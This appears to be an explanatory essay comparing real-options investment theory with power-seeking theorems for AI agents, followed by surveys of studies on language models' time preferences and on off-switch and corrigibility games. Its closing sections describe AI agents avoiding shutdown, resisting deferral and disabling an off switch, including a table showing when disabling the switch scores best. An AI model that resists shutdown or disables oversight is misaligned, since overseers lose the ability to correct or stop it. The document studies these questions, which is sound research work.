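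Starting now brings an expected $100 this year and every year after, with a present value of 100 + 100/r. Waiting brings nothing this year and $150 a year from next year on, which is worth 150/r. Waiting therefore gains

150/r − (100 + 100/r) = 50/r − 100.

| Discount rate | Start now | Wait a year | Value of flexibility | Value of flexibility × r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,100 | $1,500 | $400 | $40 |
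| 5% | $2,100 | $3,000 | $900 | $45 |
| 2% | $5,100 | $7,500 | $2,400 | $48 |

The investor should wait at any discount rate below 50 percent, and the gain from waiting grows without limit as the rate falls. In the widget factory example, by contrast, flexibility is worth $86 at 10 percent and nothing at 5 percent.

A rule from Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) explains the difference. A firm should invest if delay would cost more than the expected loss from a mistake, which is the probability that next period's news will reveal one multiplied by its expected size. For the two projects, delay costs $100. The probability of a mistake is one half, and being in the wrong project would lose the investor $100 a year forever. That loss is worth 100/r today, so it grows as the rate falls.

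The widget firm's mistake instead shrinks as the discount rate falls and eventually disappears, because its only alternative to building is worth nothing and, at a low enough rate, even a disappointing factory is worth building. A patient investor who picked the wrong project also owns something valuable, but has given up a more valuable project. The projects cost nothing to start, so the investor's only irreversible loss is the chance to choose the other one.

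In Bernanke's main example, oil exporters have unexpectedly formed a cartel, and investors in an importing country can convert their resources into energy-using or energy-saving machines. Both kinds of machine always earn something, while unused resources earn nothing. Investors may still wait to invest until they know whether the cartel will survive.

Suppose an energy-saving machine earns $100 a year whether or not the cartel survives, while an energy-using machine earns $50 a year if the cartel survives and $150 if it collapses. The two outcomes are equally likely, and the investor will learn next year which one occurs. At a discount factor of 0.9, an energy-saving machine is worth $1,000 today and an energy-using one $950, but waiting a year and then choosing the better machine is worth $1,125.

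More generally, investors in this example with a discount factor of 0.9 should wait if each of the three possible earnings is less than about 82 percent of the next higher one. At a discount factor of 0.98, the threshold rises to 96 percent, so more patient investors wait even when the machines differ less. Bernanke also points out that higher returns can stop investment. If the lowest return rises tenfold, the middle one a hundredfold and the highest a thousandfold, every machine becomes more valuable, but choosing the right one also matters more, so investors may wait.

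In *To Invest or Not To Invest*, Bobtcheff and Villeneuve (2007) study a choice between two mutually exclusive projects when input and output prices both fluctuate. They prove that if the two projects have the same payoff, investing immediately is never optimal, however large that payoff is. They compare the investor to Buridan's ass, the hypothetical donkey that starves because it can't choose between two equally good piles of hay.

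When two projects are tied, it is better to wait briefly than to choose immediately. Suppose each project is worth $100 and the gap between their values has a standard deviation of $20 after a year. After one day, the standard deviation is about $1.05, and the option to take whichever project is then ahead is worth about 42 cents. If the projects pay out 4 percent a year, a day's delay costs about 1 cent. As the delay gets shorter, the gain falls with the square root of time while the cost falls in direct proportion to time, so at any discount rate a short enough delay gains more than it costs.

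### Total value and value per year

In the table for the two projects, the value of flexibility is six times as high at a discount rate of 2 percent as at 10 percent. A payment of c every year, starting next year, has a present value of c/r, so multiplying a present value by r converts it to an equivalent yearly payment. For the value of flexibility, that payment rises only from $40 at 10 percent to $48 at 2 percent. Once the investor has chosen a project, the choice is worth an extra $50 a year on average at any discount rate. Most of the increase in total value comes from giving more weight to distant years.

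The rest comes from the cost of waiting. The investor gives up an expected $100 once, which is equivalent to $10 a year forever at a 10 percent discount rate but $2 a year at 2 percent. The value of flexibility per year is therefore 50 − 100r dollars, which approaches $50 as the discount rate r approaches zero.

POWER includes the same conversion. Its factor (1 − γ)/γ equals r when γ = 1/(1 + r). Turner and colleagues introduce it because the average value of any state with positive rewards grows without limit as γ approaches 1. For the same decision, an economist may report that patience makes flexibility six times as valuable, while a computer scientist reports an increase of one fifth.

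The conversion multiplies the values of both options by the same number, so it cannot change which is better at a given discount rate, but it does change comparisons between discount rates. A position's total value may rise as r falls only because its owner counts more years, so the rise is weak evidence that patience makes options more important relative to other things.

### An agent that knows the better project

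The two-project problem can be written as an MDP with one state for each project and an "undecided" state with no reward. An agent that knows its reward function knows which project pays $150 a year. At a discount rate of 10 percent, starting that project now is worth $1,650, and starting it next year is worth $1,500. Waiting costs $150 at every discount rate and gains nothing, so even an extremely patient agent starts immediately.

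An analyst who does not know which project pays more can still calculate POWER. If the two possibilities are equally likely, the undecided state has a POWER of 150, because the agent will go from there to whichever project pays more. Each project has a POWER of 100, the average of 150 and 50. The undecided state's POWER is therefore 50 higher at any discount rate, the same as the extra $50 a year in the investor's calculation. POWER leaves out the present reward, so it does not include the cost of spending this year undecided.

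The high POWER of the undecided state means that an agent starting there will do well on average. The agent does well by leaving at once for the better project, so high POWER does not imply that it will stay. Kreps's formula does not imply delay either. It gives the value of a menu to someone who will know their taste when they choose, and once they know it, they have no reason to put off ordering.

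An MDP can also represent the investor who waits. The analyst replaces the single undecided state with one state in which the investor does not know which project is better and two in which the investor knows. Waiting in the first state leads to each of the other two with equal probability. The reward is always money, and the best policy is to wait if the discount rate is below 50 percent. Waiting can be worthwhile because the investor learns which project is better.

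### Options that take time to reach

Even an agent that knows its rewards may move toward a position with more options if it is patient. Suppose the agent can either move immediately to a final state X or take a path of d steps without reward and then choose between two other final states, Y and Z. It can stay in any final state forever. The rewards of the three final states, x, y and z, are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

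Let m be the higher of y and z. If the agent goes to X, it collects x at every step from the first. If it takes the path, it collects m at every step, but starts d steps later, which multiplies the total by γᵈ. The path is therefore better when

γᵈ × m > x.

Since x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that it falls below γᵈm is γᵈm itself. The higher of two uniform draws averages 2/3, so the share of reward functions that favor the path is

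(2/3)γᵈ.

| Steps without reward (d) | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 60% | 66% | 67% |
| 5 | 39% | 63% | 66% |
| 20 | 8% | 55% | 65% |

With no delay, two thirds of reward functions favor the side with two of the three final states, whatever the discount rate. With a delay of five steps, most reward functions favor X when γ is 0.9 and the pair when γ is 0.99. The majority changes at a γ of about 0.944, a discount rate of 5.9 percent per step.

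Turner and colleagues show that an agent's best plan can change with γ only if the environment allows delayed gratification, meaning a choice between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. They also prove that if all rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, each final state is equally likely to be the best in the limit of full patience. In one example, a small grid with eleven places where the agent can stay, a fully patient agent avoids any given place under 10/11 of reward functions.

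A less patient agent may not find so many alternatives worth the delay. If ten final states were d unrewarded steps away and one was available at once, the share that favored the ten would be (10/11)γᵈ. With d = 5 and γ = 0.9, the share is 54 percent. Adding more distant states could not raise it above 59 percent, because an agent with a reward of more than 0.59 at X would stay there even if a distant state offered the maximum of 1.

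The individual agents behind these percentages do not value having a choice. Suppose an agent's rewards are 0.6 at X, 0.9 at Y and 0.3 at Z, and the path takes five steps. The agent takes the path if its discount rate is below about 8.4 percent, and it plans from the start to settle in Y. Removing Z would not change its behavior. The two-project investor, by contrast, would pay up to $400 at a 10 percent discount rate to keep the second project available, without knowing whether it will turn out better. In the agent's case, a second final state matters only because some other reward functions make Z the destination worth traveling to.

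The assumption that the path gives no reward also matters. Suppose each state on the path has its own independent reward, again uniform between 0 and 1. The share that favors the path then becomes

(1 − γᵈ)/2 + (2/3)γᵈ.

With five steps, 60 percent of agents favor the path when γ is 0.9, and 66 percent do when γ is 0.99. A majority now favors the path at any positive γ, however impatient the agents are, because traveling is worth as much on average as staying in X. The majority still grows as agents become more patient. Whether traveling to a position with more options is worse than staying or equally good on average therefore matters as much as how patient the agents are.

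Turner and colleagues derive the same expression for the POWER of a state from which the agent must take d steps before it can choose between two final states. Delay reduces POWER by giving more weight to steps over which the agent has no control. In another of their examples, one state leads immediately to a choice between two final states, and another leads to a choice among three after a one-step delay. The first has a POWER of 2/3 and the second 1/2 + γ/4, so the second has more POWER when γ exceeds 2/3, that is, when the discount rate is below 50 percent.

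The two-project investor has the same break-even rate because in both cases the recurring gain is half the initial loss. In the POWER comparison, the delay lowers the average reward by 1/6 for one step, from 2/3 to 1/2, and the third option then raises it by 1/12 at every later step, from 2/3 to 3/4. The investor gives up $100 once to gain $50 a year. Waiting is therefore better in both cases at any rate below 50 percent. But the investor makes this calculation without knowing which project is better, while the POWER comparison averages over agents that each know which option is best for them.

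## Where the assumptions of the two frameworks diverge

Real options theory and the power-seeking theorems use nearly the same formula to value positions, but they make different assumptions about the decision maker and its surroundings, so a conclusion from one may not hold in the other.

| | Real options theory | Power-seeking theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Who is uncertain | The investor, about future prices or facts | The analyst, about the agent's rewards |
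| Typical behavior | Holding back from a commitment | Moving toward a position with more options |
| Costs | Come with particular acts, such as building | Can fall on any state, like other rewards |
| Discount rate | Depends largely on markets | A setting that a developer or analyst chooses |
| Rivals | Many models include them | The basic theorems have one agent |
| Limit of full patience | The investor may never commit | The agent settles into its best state or cycle |

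### Uncertainty

The widget firm waits because new information about the price could change its decision. In the theorems, only the analyst is uncertain, so new information about the agent's rewards changes the analyst's prediction but not the agent's behavior.

Turner and colleagues point out that their results hold even when the analyst knows the reward function, because the count covers every way of reassigning that function's rewards among the states. But such an analyst has little use for the count, since they can work out the agent's best plan directly.

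More uncertainty makes options more valuable on average in both frameworks, but only the investor responds by waiting longer. In the McDonald–Siegel model with a 4 percent discount rate and no growth, doubling the volatility from 20 to 40 percent raises the investment threshold from 2.0 to 3.7 times cost. In the eight-state maze, doubling the spread of possible rewards, from a range of 0 to 1 to a range of −0.5 to 1.5, is the same as doubling every reward and subtracting 0.5. This leaves each agent's best plan unchanged but doubles the gap in POWER between the right room and the dead end, from 0.17 to 0.33.

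An AI agent could know its goal and still be unsure of the facts, like a robot looking for oil that does not know where to drill. The economists' reasons for waiting fully apply to such an agent, but the theorems do not cover it because they assume an agent that sees its whole environment.

### Keeping options and acquiring them

Some of the behavior the theorems describe resembles an investor's restraint. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. Breaking the vase would strictly reduce the robot's options, so their results suggest that optimal agents tend not to break it immediately. A planner who leaves a forest standing also keeps options open, but does so in order to learn.

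Irreversibility matters in both frameworks. Turner and colleagues prove that, when rewards lie between 0 and 1, two states that an agent can move between in one step in either direction differ in POWER by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 at a discount factor γ of 0.99. A patient agent therefore gains or loses much POWER only through moves that it cannot quickly undo. In the left room of the maze, the upper and lower states differ in POWER by 0.056 when γ is 0.5, and by less than 0.001 when γ is 0.99.

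However, people usually picture a power-seeking agent as one that acquires more options. A counterpart in economics is the growth option, where a company spends money now so that it can make further investments later. Stewart Myers, who coined the term "real options" in 1977, argued that much of a company's value can come from such opportunities.

Suppose a company can build a full plant five years from now only if it first builds a pilot plant, which costs $35 million and earns nothing. The full plant will cost $100 million and earn either $12 million or $3 million a year forever, starting a year after construction. The two outcomes are equally likely, and the company will know which one to expect before it has to build.

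| Discount rate | Value of the right to build | Value minus cost of pilot | Value of flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6m | −$29m | $6m |
| 6% | $37m | $2m | $19m |
| 4% | $82m | $47m | $10m |
| 2% | $249m | $214m | $0 |

The company should build the pilot at any discount rate below about 6.2 percent. The last column shows how much the company gains by deciding in five years whether to build the plant, instead of committing today to build or not to build. At a rate of 2 percent this gain is zero, because even a plant that earns $3 million a year is worth $150 million, so the company would build it anyway. A very patient company therefore pays for the pilot to gain access to the plant, not for the chance to decline it. An agent that knows its rewards is in a similar position when it moves toward several final states but already intends to reach a particular one.

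If the full plant instead has a market value of either $200 million or $50 million, regardless of the company's own discount rate, the pilot is worthwhile when that rate is below about 7.4 percent. A lower discount rate then makes the company more willing to buy the right to build. If the company already has a right that does not expire, a lower rate makes it wait longer to build, as in the McDonald–Siegel model with growth held fixed.

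Greater patience makes a growth option more attractive here because the cost comes before the benefit. Quah and Strulovici's theorems extend this result, under the conditions given earlier, to projects that take years of spending. A more patient company persists at least as long as a less patient one and has at least as much capital at every date.

The effect can reverse if the costs come last, as with a mine that its owner must eventually clean up. It also reverses if the completed plant's payout rate stays fixed when the discount rate falls, as in the McDonald–Siegel model, because the right to build is then worth less.

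### Costs that come with the option

An investor knows which actions cost money. In the widget example, building a factory always costs $800, and waiting always loses a year's revenue. The symmetry argument instead assumes that any state can have any reward, so a large cost is as likely to apply to the alternative as to the route to more options.

Suppose an agent can settle in state X at once, or pass through an intermediate state and then settle in Y or Z. The rewards of X, Y and Z are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Passing through the intermediate state carries a one-time penalty of 5. The middle column of the table gives the share of agents that should go through the intermediate state. The last column gives that share when the penalty is equally likely to fall on any of the four states and the other three have uniform rewards.

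| Discount factor | Cost always on the route to Y and Z | Cost equally likely on any state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 15% | 54% |
| 0.99 | 61% | 65% |
| 0.999 | 66% | 67% |

At a discount factor of 0.9, most agents take the route to more options if the cost can fall anywhere, but few do if the cost always comes with that route. The two proportions converge as agents become more patient, because a one-time cost matters less relative to an endless stream of rewards. The theorems' conclusion therefore still holds for a sufficiently patient agent who faces a one-time cost.

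The preference for Y and Z over X may not hold if the cost recurs. If Y and Z each cost 0.3 per step to maintain, only 38 percent of fully patient agents choose them over X. Defending territory or keeping spare computers running would be recurring costs. Like a firm's yearly lease payments, these costs do not become negligible with greater patience.

### Where the discount rate comes from

An investor's discount rate depends heavily on the return that shareholders and lenders require, which reflects interest rates, their attitude to risk and what they could earn elsewhere. Quah and Strulovici examine a standard model of asset prices in which projects are discounted according to how much society values extra consumption at each date. They show that when the typical person in this model is less averse to risk, future payoffs are discounted less, so projects are worth more and continue for longer.

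An agent's discount factor, γ, is not tied to an external benchmark in this way. Turner and colleagues treat it as a variable that can take any value from 0 to 1. In practice, a developer chooses it before training, often setting it below 1 partly because this makes learning more stable.

A trained agent may not discount the future at the rate its developer chose. The CoinRun agent learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin. Similarly, an agent could learn habits that score well over short training episodes without learning any consistent way to weigh delayed rewards. A theorem about optimal agents at γ = 0.99 therefore doesn't automatically apply to an agent trained with γ = 0.99.

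### The same behavior at a different discount factor

Observing an agent's behavior isn't enough to determine how patient it is. Turner's thesis lists among its results a way to transfer incentives from one discount rate to another, which appears as Proposition E.30 in the paper on optimal policies. For any reward function and any two discount factors strictly between 0 and 1, the proposition constructs a new reward function that has exactly the same optimal behavior at the second discount factor as the original has at the first.

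Suppose an agent can go directly to X, where it receives 0.6 per step forever, or through an unrewarded corridor to Y, where it receives 0.9 per step forever. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, X is worth 6 and entering the corridor is worth 8.1, so the agent enters the corridor. With γ = 0.5, X is worth 1.2 and entering the corridor is worth 0.9, so the agent goes to X.

We now set each state's reward to its old total value minus the new discount factor times the highest total value the agent could have had at the next step.

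| State | Reward at γ = 0.9 | Total value | Equivalent reward at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 7.29 | 3.24 |
| X | 0.6 | 6.00 | 3.00 |
| Corridor | 0 | 8.10 | 3.60 |
| Y | 0.9 | 9.00 | 4.50 |

With the new rewards and γ = 0.5, every state has the same total value as before, and the agent again enters the corridor. An observer could explain this choice by saying that the agent is willing to wait for Y, or that it is impatient and likes the corridor.

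Changing the environment could help distinguish the two. Suppose the agent learns that the far end of the corridor is blocked, so anything that enters must stay there. The patient agent now goes to X, since the corridor is worth nothing to it. The impatient agent still enters the corridor, which is worth 7.2 to it forever, compared with 6 for X.

The proposition also qualifies the claim that patient agents seek more power. Suppose an agent can reach one final state immediately or choose between two others after five unrewarded steps. If rewards are drawn from the same distribution at both discount factors, 39 percent of agents choose the two distant states at γ = 0.9, and 63 percent do at γ = 0.99. But applying Turner's construction to each agent with γ = 0.99 produces a population with γ = 0.9 in which 63 percent still choose the distant states. The effect of patience therefore depends on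 keeping the distribution of goals fixed, much as its effect on an investor depends on whether growth or the payout rate stays fixed.

Economists can often avoid this problem because they observe payoffs in dollars. If an investor who cares only about the money chooses $105 in a year over $100 today, their discount rate is below 5 percent.

### Time preferences of language models

Researchers have asked similar questions of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers who train these models by reinforcement learning often set the discount factor γ to 1 within a single answer, but this is little evidence of how a model would compare a dollar today with a dollar in five years.

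In one of the tests in *EconEvals* (2025), a model chooses for a user between $100 now and a larger sum in a month, six months, a year or five years. The larger sums correspond to yearly interest rates from 1 to 20 percent. If the model's choices are consistent enough, the point at which it switches implies a discount rate.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) uses a 27-item questionnaire that psychologists give to people. In its usual scoring formula, a payment D days away is worth 1/(1 + kD) of its face value. The paper reports that k was about 0.013 for people and between three and eight times lower for language models. At these values, $100 in 100 days is worth about $43 today to a person and between $70 and $86 to a model. The models therefore discount less than people do, but more than an investor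 using a rate of 5 percent a year, who would value the payment at about $99.

Such estimates assume that a model has a stable discount rate, but many models seem to lack one. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models a choice between smaller, sooner payments and larger, later ones. A consistent chooser would pick the later payment more often when it was larger or the delay was shorter. The fitted choices of most models did not follow this pattern, including those of several models that reason before answering. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that reasoning step by step made a smaller model more biased toward the present and a larger one more patient.

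Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models take account of a deadline. They offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, with a deadline of one to five years that only the first option could meet. About half the time, the small model at the center of their study chose the option that would arrive too late, mostly because of the order in which the options appeared. Of the 30 models they compared, only leading commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and models from the Claude family, chose correctly at least 95 percent of the time. When a weaker model chooses the later reward, it may therefore be failing to understand the question rather than showing patience.

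A stopping problem measures the discount factor more indirectly. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had models with publicly available parameters search for a job. In each period, the model could accept the offered wage forever or wait for another offer. If offers are equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100 and the unemployed receive nothing, the lowest acceptable wage is $27 for a discount factor of 0.5, $63 for 0.9 and $87 for 0.99. A researcher can therefore infer a model's discount factor from the wages it accepts.

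Cook and colleagues suspected that language models would be impatient, because training rewards them for satisfying users quickly. They found that choices in the job search were harder to reconcile with consistent preferences than choices about dividing money, and that the preferences they implied were more fragile. The models' written reasoning also suggested that they recognized well-known economic problems. If a model is recalling a textbook solution, its choices may reflect its knowledge of economics more than its own priorities.

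It is also unclear whose preferences these tests measure. *EconEvals* asks for a choice on a user's behalf. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model wrote that it had no use for money and had based its answers on how people commonly discount. That explanation may be wrong, both because a model's account of its own answers can be wrong and because copying human discounting exactly would not produce the lower rates that Rios-Sialer and colleagues found. Even so, a model could give patient financial advice and take shortcuts in its own work, or the reverse.

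Whatever these tendencies are, developers can change them, but an investor cannot change the market's required return in the same way. Rios-Sialer and colleagues altered a model's internal activity as it ran, which multiplied the odds that it would prefer a long-term answer to a short-term one by about 3.4. Larger alterations made its writing worse. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) applies a similar method to advice about taking money now or later, using a direction in the model's internal activity learned from answers that did not involve such sums. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), Buchanan and Foster studied risk instead of time and trained a model to closely match chosen levels of risk tolerance.

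Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, face a practical version of the problem behind Proposition E.30. They study games in which players contribute to a common good or share a limited resource. A model that contributes little may care little about the other player, discount future benefits, or fail to plan beyond the current round, so they estimate these tendencies together. They also find that social and environmental preferences measured by standard questionnaires do not consistently predict what models do in the games. They do not make this comparison for time preferences, but the result is a reason to doubt that a model's answers to questions about delayed payments would predict how it pursues a long task.

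### Rivals

Competition can remove an investor's reason to wait. Suppose there is room for only one widget factory, and a rival may build it during the year. At a 10 percent discount rate, building now is worth $300, and waiting is worth $386 if the rival doesn't build. The firm should therefore build now if the chance that the rival builds exceeds 22 percent. This threshold rises to about 50 percent at a 12 percent discount rate and falls to only 3 percent at an 8 percent rate, where the firm would gain little by waiting even without a rival.

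The pressure to invest early is greater if the rival is also deciding when to build. Suppose two firms could each build the same $100 million project, but only the first to build gets anything. A firm with no rival might wait until the project was worth $200 million. But if one firm plans to invest at $200 million, the other does better by investing at $199 million, which gives the first a reason to go lower. This continues until the project is worth little more than it costs. Steven Grenadier found in 2002 that competition similarly leads firms that share a market and add capacity over time to invest when NPV is barely above zero.

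In the winner-take-all case, a firm invests once the project's value roughly equals its cost, whatever the discount rate, so a lower rate no longer makes the firm wait for a higher value. If the project's cash flows are fixed, a lower rate makes the firm invest sooner, because it raises the project's value, which then reaches the cost earlier.

But rivals can also strengthen the motive to acquire options. Nalin Kulatilaka and Enrico Perotti argued in 1998 that an early investment can discourage competitors from entering or expanding, and that greater uncertainty may then favor investing early. Quah and Strulovici note that if each player's effort makes the others want to try harder, a change in the discount rate that increases one player's effort increases everyone's.

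The basic power-seeking theorems treat other agents as part of an environment with fixed rules. The agent already knows its rewards and surroundings, so waiting for information has no value that a rival could reduce. But a rival can make distant options less attractive. In the five-step example, if a rival has a 10 percent chance at each step of taking both distant states and leaving the agent with nothing, the share of agents that set out for those states at γ = 0.99 falls from 63 to 37 percent. Most agents then prefer the single nearby state.

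The theorems also do not show that gaining options means taking them from others. Turner and colleagues say they do not yet formally understand when POWER-seeking agents would disempower anyone else. They cite experiments with a related measure, empowerment, which is roughly how much an agent's actions can affect what it later observes. A computer player that tried to minimize a human player's empowerment became an adversary, while programs that tried to maximize a human's empowerment were helpful. An agent's effect on other people therefore depends on how it uses its influence, as well as on how much it has.

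### The limit of full patience

As the discount rate falls toward a project's growth rate, the McDonald–Siegel investor requires an ever higher project value before investing, and in the limit never invests. By contrast, Turner and colleagues prove that in an MDP with finitely many states, the optimal behavior for a given reward function can change only a limited number of times as the discount factor γ rises toward 1. Once γ is high enough, this behavior stops changing, and the agent heads for the state or cycle with the highest average reward.

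This difference arises because the investor's project can always become more valuable, while a finite MDP has a best place to settle. An investor with a limited range of outcomes also commits eventually. Suppose the owner of a painting gets one offer a year, equally likely to be any multiple of $10,000 up to $100,000. At any discount rate below about 1.1 percent, the owner should hold out for $100,000, which takes ten offers on average. Lowering the rate further doesn't change this strategy.

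Conversely, an agent whose resources can grow without limit may never spend them. Suppose its resources grow by 1 percent per step until it spends them all on its goal, and its reward is proportional to the amount spent. With a discount factor of γ = 0.98, it should spend everything at once. With γ = 0.995, waiting one more step is always worth about 0.5 percent more, so it keeps accumulating forever. An investor whose project grows in value faster than the discount rate likewise never invests.

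Turner and colleagues' strongest results on shutdown concern average reward over an endless future, so they predict where an agent tends to end up but not how soon. On these results, an agent has a reason to avoid permanent shutdown but none to resist a pause of a thousand steps, provided the pause leaves its later options intact. With a discount factor of γ = 0.999, the agent would lose about 1 percent of its future value from a ten-step pause without reward and all of it from permanent shutdown without reward.

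## AI agents that are uncertain about their own goals

In the power-seeking theorems, the agent knows its goal and has nothing to learn by waiting. An agent built to serve a person whose wishes it only partly knows has the same choice as an investor. It can act on its best guess, perhaps irreversibly, or wait and learn more.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that is considering an action worth U to a person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot's goal is to get the best result for the person. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch; switch itself off, which is worth zero; or propose the action and let the person allow it or switch the robot off.

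*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the off-switch game. An assistant could book Alice an expensive hotel, whose value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, there is a 60 percent chance that Alice approves, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

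A well-informed person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so letting that person decide is worth the average of whichever is higher, U or zero. A robot deciding alone can get only the higher of average U and zero, which is never more than the value of letting the person decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the gain from deferring is the smaller of two amounts, the average benefit from allowing good actions and the average loss from failing to stop bad ones. For the hotel these are 18 and 8, so the gain is 8. Quasi-option value is likewise the smaller of a call and a put.

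The gain depends on a link between the person's decision and U. If lightning were as likely to switch off a helpful robot as a harmful one, the robot would learn nothing about its goal from being switched off. Uncertainty about the state of the world does not create this link. In a model from *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), the reward after shutdown is zero forever. An agent in that model that expects a positive total reward from continuing has no reason to choose shutdown, however unsure it is about its surroundings.

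### The cost of waiting for an answer

The original game has no delay. Suppose instead that the person takes one step to answer, and that the action is equally likely to be worth +100 or −80. Acting now is worth 10 on average. Asking is worth 50γ, where γ is the discount factor, because the person allows the action only when it is worth +100 and the benefit arrives a step later. Asking is better if γ exceeds 0.2. If the bad outcome is only −20, acting now is worth 40, and asking is better only if γ exceeds 0.8.

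In general, when acting has a positive average value, the robot should ask if

γ > (average of U) / (average of the higher of U and zero).

Patience therefore makes the robot more inclined to defer in this game, whereas in the theorems it tends to make an agent avoid shutdown. The results differ because an agent that knows its goal loses future reward when someone switches it off, while the uncertain robot expects a well-informed person to switch it off only when continuing would do harm.

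A robot that is confident gains little by asking. If the hotel's value to Alice lies between −10 and 90, booking immediately is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5, so the assistant should ask only if γ exceeds 0.988. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, it could wait about three months for her reply. But if there is a 1 percent chance each day that someone else takes the room, it should wait no more than a day. If Alice could cancel for free, the assistant should book first and ask afterwards, because the booking would be reversible.

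The robot's discount factor should also match the person's. If the possible outcomes are +100 and −20, a robot with γ = 0.7 acts without asking and gets the person 40 on average. A person with γ = 0.99 would have preferred the robot to ask, because asking is worth 49.5 to them.

### People who make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not let the toddler switch it off, because it is fairly sure what it ought to do and the toddler's decision would reveal little about whether the car is right.

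The table shows how patient a robot must be to defer to someone who gives the wrong answer with a fixed probability.

| Value of the action | No errors | 5% errors | 10% errors | 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +100 or −80 | γ > 0.20 | γ > 0.22 | γ > 0.24 | γ > 0.31 |
| +100 or −20 | γ > 0.80 | γ > 0.85 | γ > 0.91 | Never |
| Anywhere from −10 to 90 | γ > 0.988 | Never | Never | Never |

In the last row, even a perfectly patient robot stops deferring once the error rate exceeds about 1.2 percent, as Neth calculates. A more confident robot would stop at a lower rate.

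People may make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this and find that the robot's deference depends on how strongly the person's decision responds to U, the action's value to that person, compared with how often the person overrules the robot's best guess. They also show that designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that knows too little about what people want can't choose useful actions to propose.

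Some uncertainty is still necessary. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot facing a person of limited rationality will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about the person's preferences. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) finds that a robot obeys too little if its model leaves out things people care about, and obeys more if the model includes irrelevant features. The paper recommends including extra features, so that errors lead to obedience.

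Neth points out that deferring is different from learning. If Alice's answer is wrong 2 percent of the time, deferring to her is worth slightly less than 40. Hearing her answer and then deciding is worth 40, because the assistant would book the hotel whatever she said. An assistant may therefore be willing to listen to Alice but unwilling to let her stop it. Neth adds that some agents would not even want to listen. For example, an agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcome may avoid information because it could be misleading.

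A perfectly rational person can also make a bad decision because they lack information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that an AI acting in such a person's interest sometimes avoids shutdown when it knows things the person does not. Allowing the two to communicate a little can make the AI defer less. *Human Control* (2023) proves that, under four conditions, an agent uncertain about its goal will shut down when it should. Two of these conditions are that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows what the person has observed.

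### A wrong model of what people want

The robot is right to overrule a toddler if its beliefs are accurate, but designers want an off switch partly in case those beliefs are wrong.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the broader framework behind the off-switch game. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an agent that can take a safe action worth 1, or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which. In 10 percent of agents, a programming error reverses a sign, so the agent calculates 54 instead of −50. A faulty agent takes the risky action whatever the person says, because it believes the result will be at least 2.

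The error causes a loss of 50 in 5 percent of cases, or 2.5 on average. No agent gains more than 2, so the project has a negative expected value whatever orders the person gives. Adding an off switch that the agent can ignore makes no difference.

Carey compares this with an agent hard-coded to obey a shutdown order. The person can order the safe action and shut down any agent that disobeys. Working agents then produce 1 and faulty ones produce 0, for an average of 0.9. Hard-coding fails if a faulty agent can avoid situations where the switch works.

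One reply is to give the agent a broader range of possible goals, so that the true goal is among them and evidence can correct its mistakes. Carey answers that the agent would have to be uncertain about everything that might matter, and exact reasoning over so many possibilities is intractable. He prefers safeguards that depend on one small, verified component. He also notes that an error in the discount rate can cause related problems.

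### After the agent has learned

The robot no longer has a reason to defer once it expects to learn nothing more from the person. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that the problem starts earlier, because an agent that foresees learning its goal may avoid shutdown now to pursue that goal later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation. In their game, the person's decision is the only source of information, and a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn from them, and then decide.

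Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth +100 or −20. The person answers after one step but is wrong 5 percent of the time. The robot could instead disable the switch and spend five steps studying the person's behavior, after which it would know for certain.

| Discount factor | Act now | Ask and defer | Disable the switch and study | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40.0 | 37.6 | 16.4 | Act now |
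| 0.9 | 40.0 | 42.3 | 29.5 | Ask and defer |
| 0.99 | 40.0 | 46.5 | 47.5 | Disable and study |

The robot defers only when its discount factor γ is between about 0.85 and 0.985. It will not wait for an answer when γ is lower, and when γ is higher it would rather spend longer finding a better answer itself, because asking is no longer the best way to learn.

In the last row, disabling the switch serves the person slightly better if the robot's beliefs are sound. Defenders of goal uncertainty can reply that the danger comes from a wrong prior (the robot's initial beliefs about what people want), not from learning. Arbital's concern is that nobody knows how to write a prior that would lead a highly capable agent to the right goal. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips and is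 unsure only which color people like best. Such an AI might ask people about the color but would see no reason to ask whether they want paperclips.

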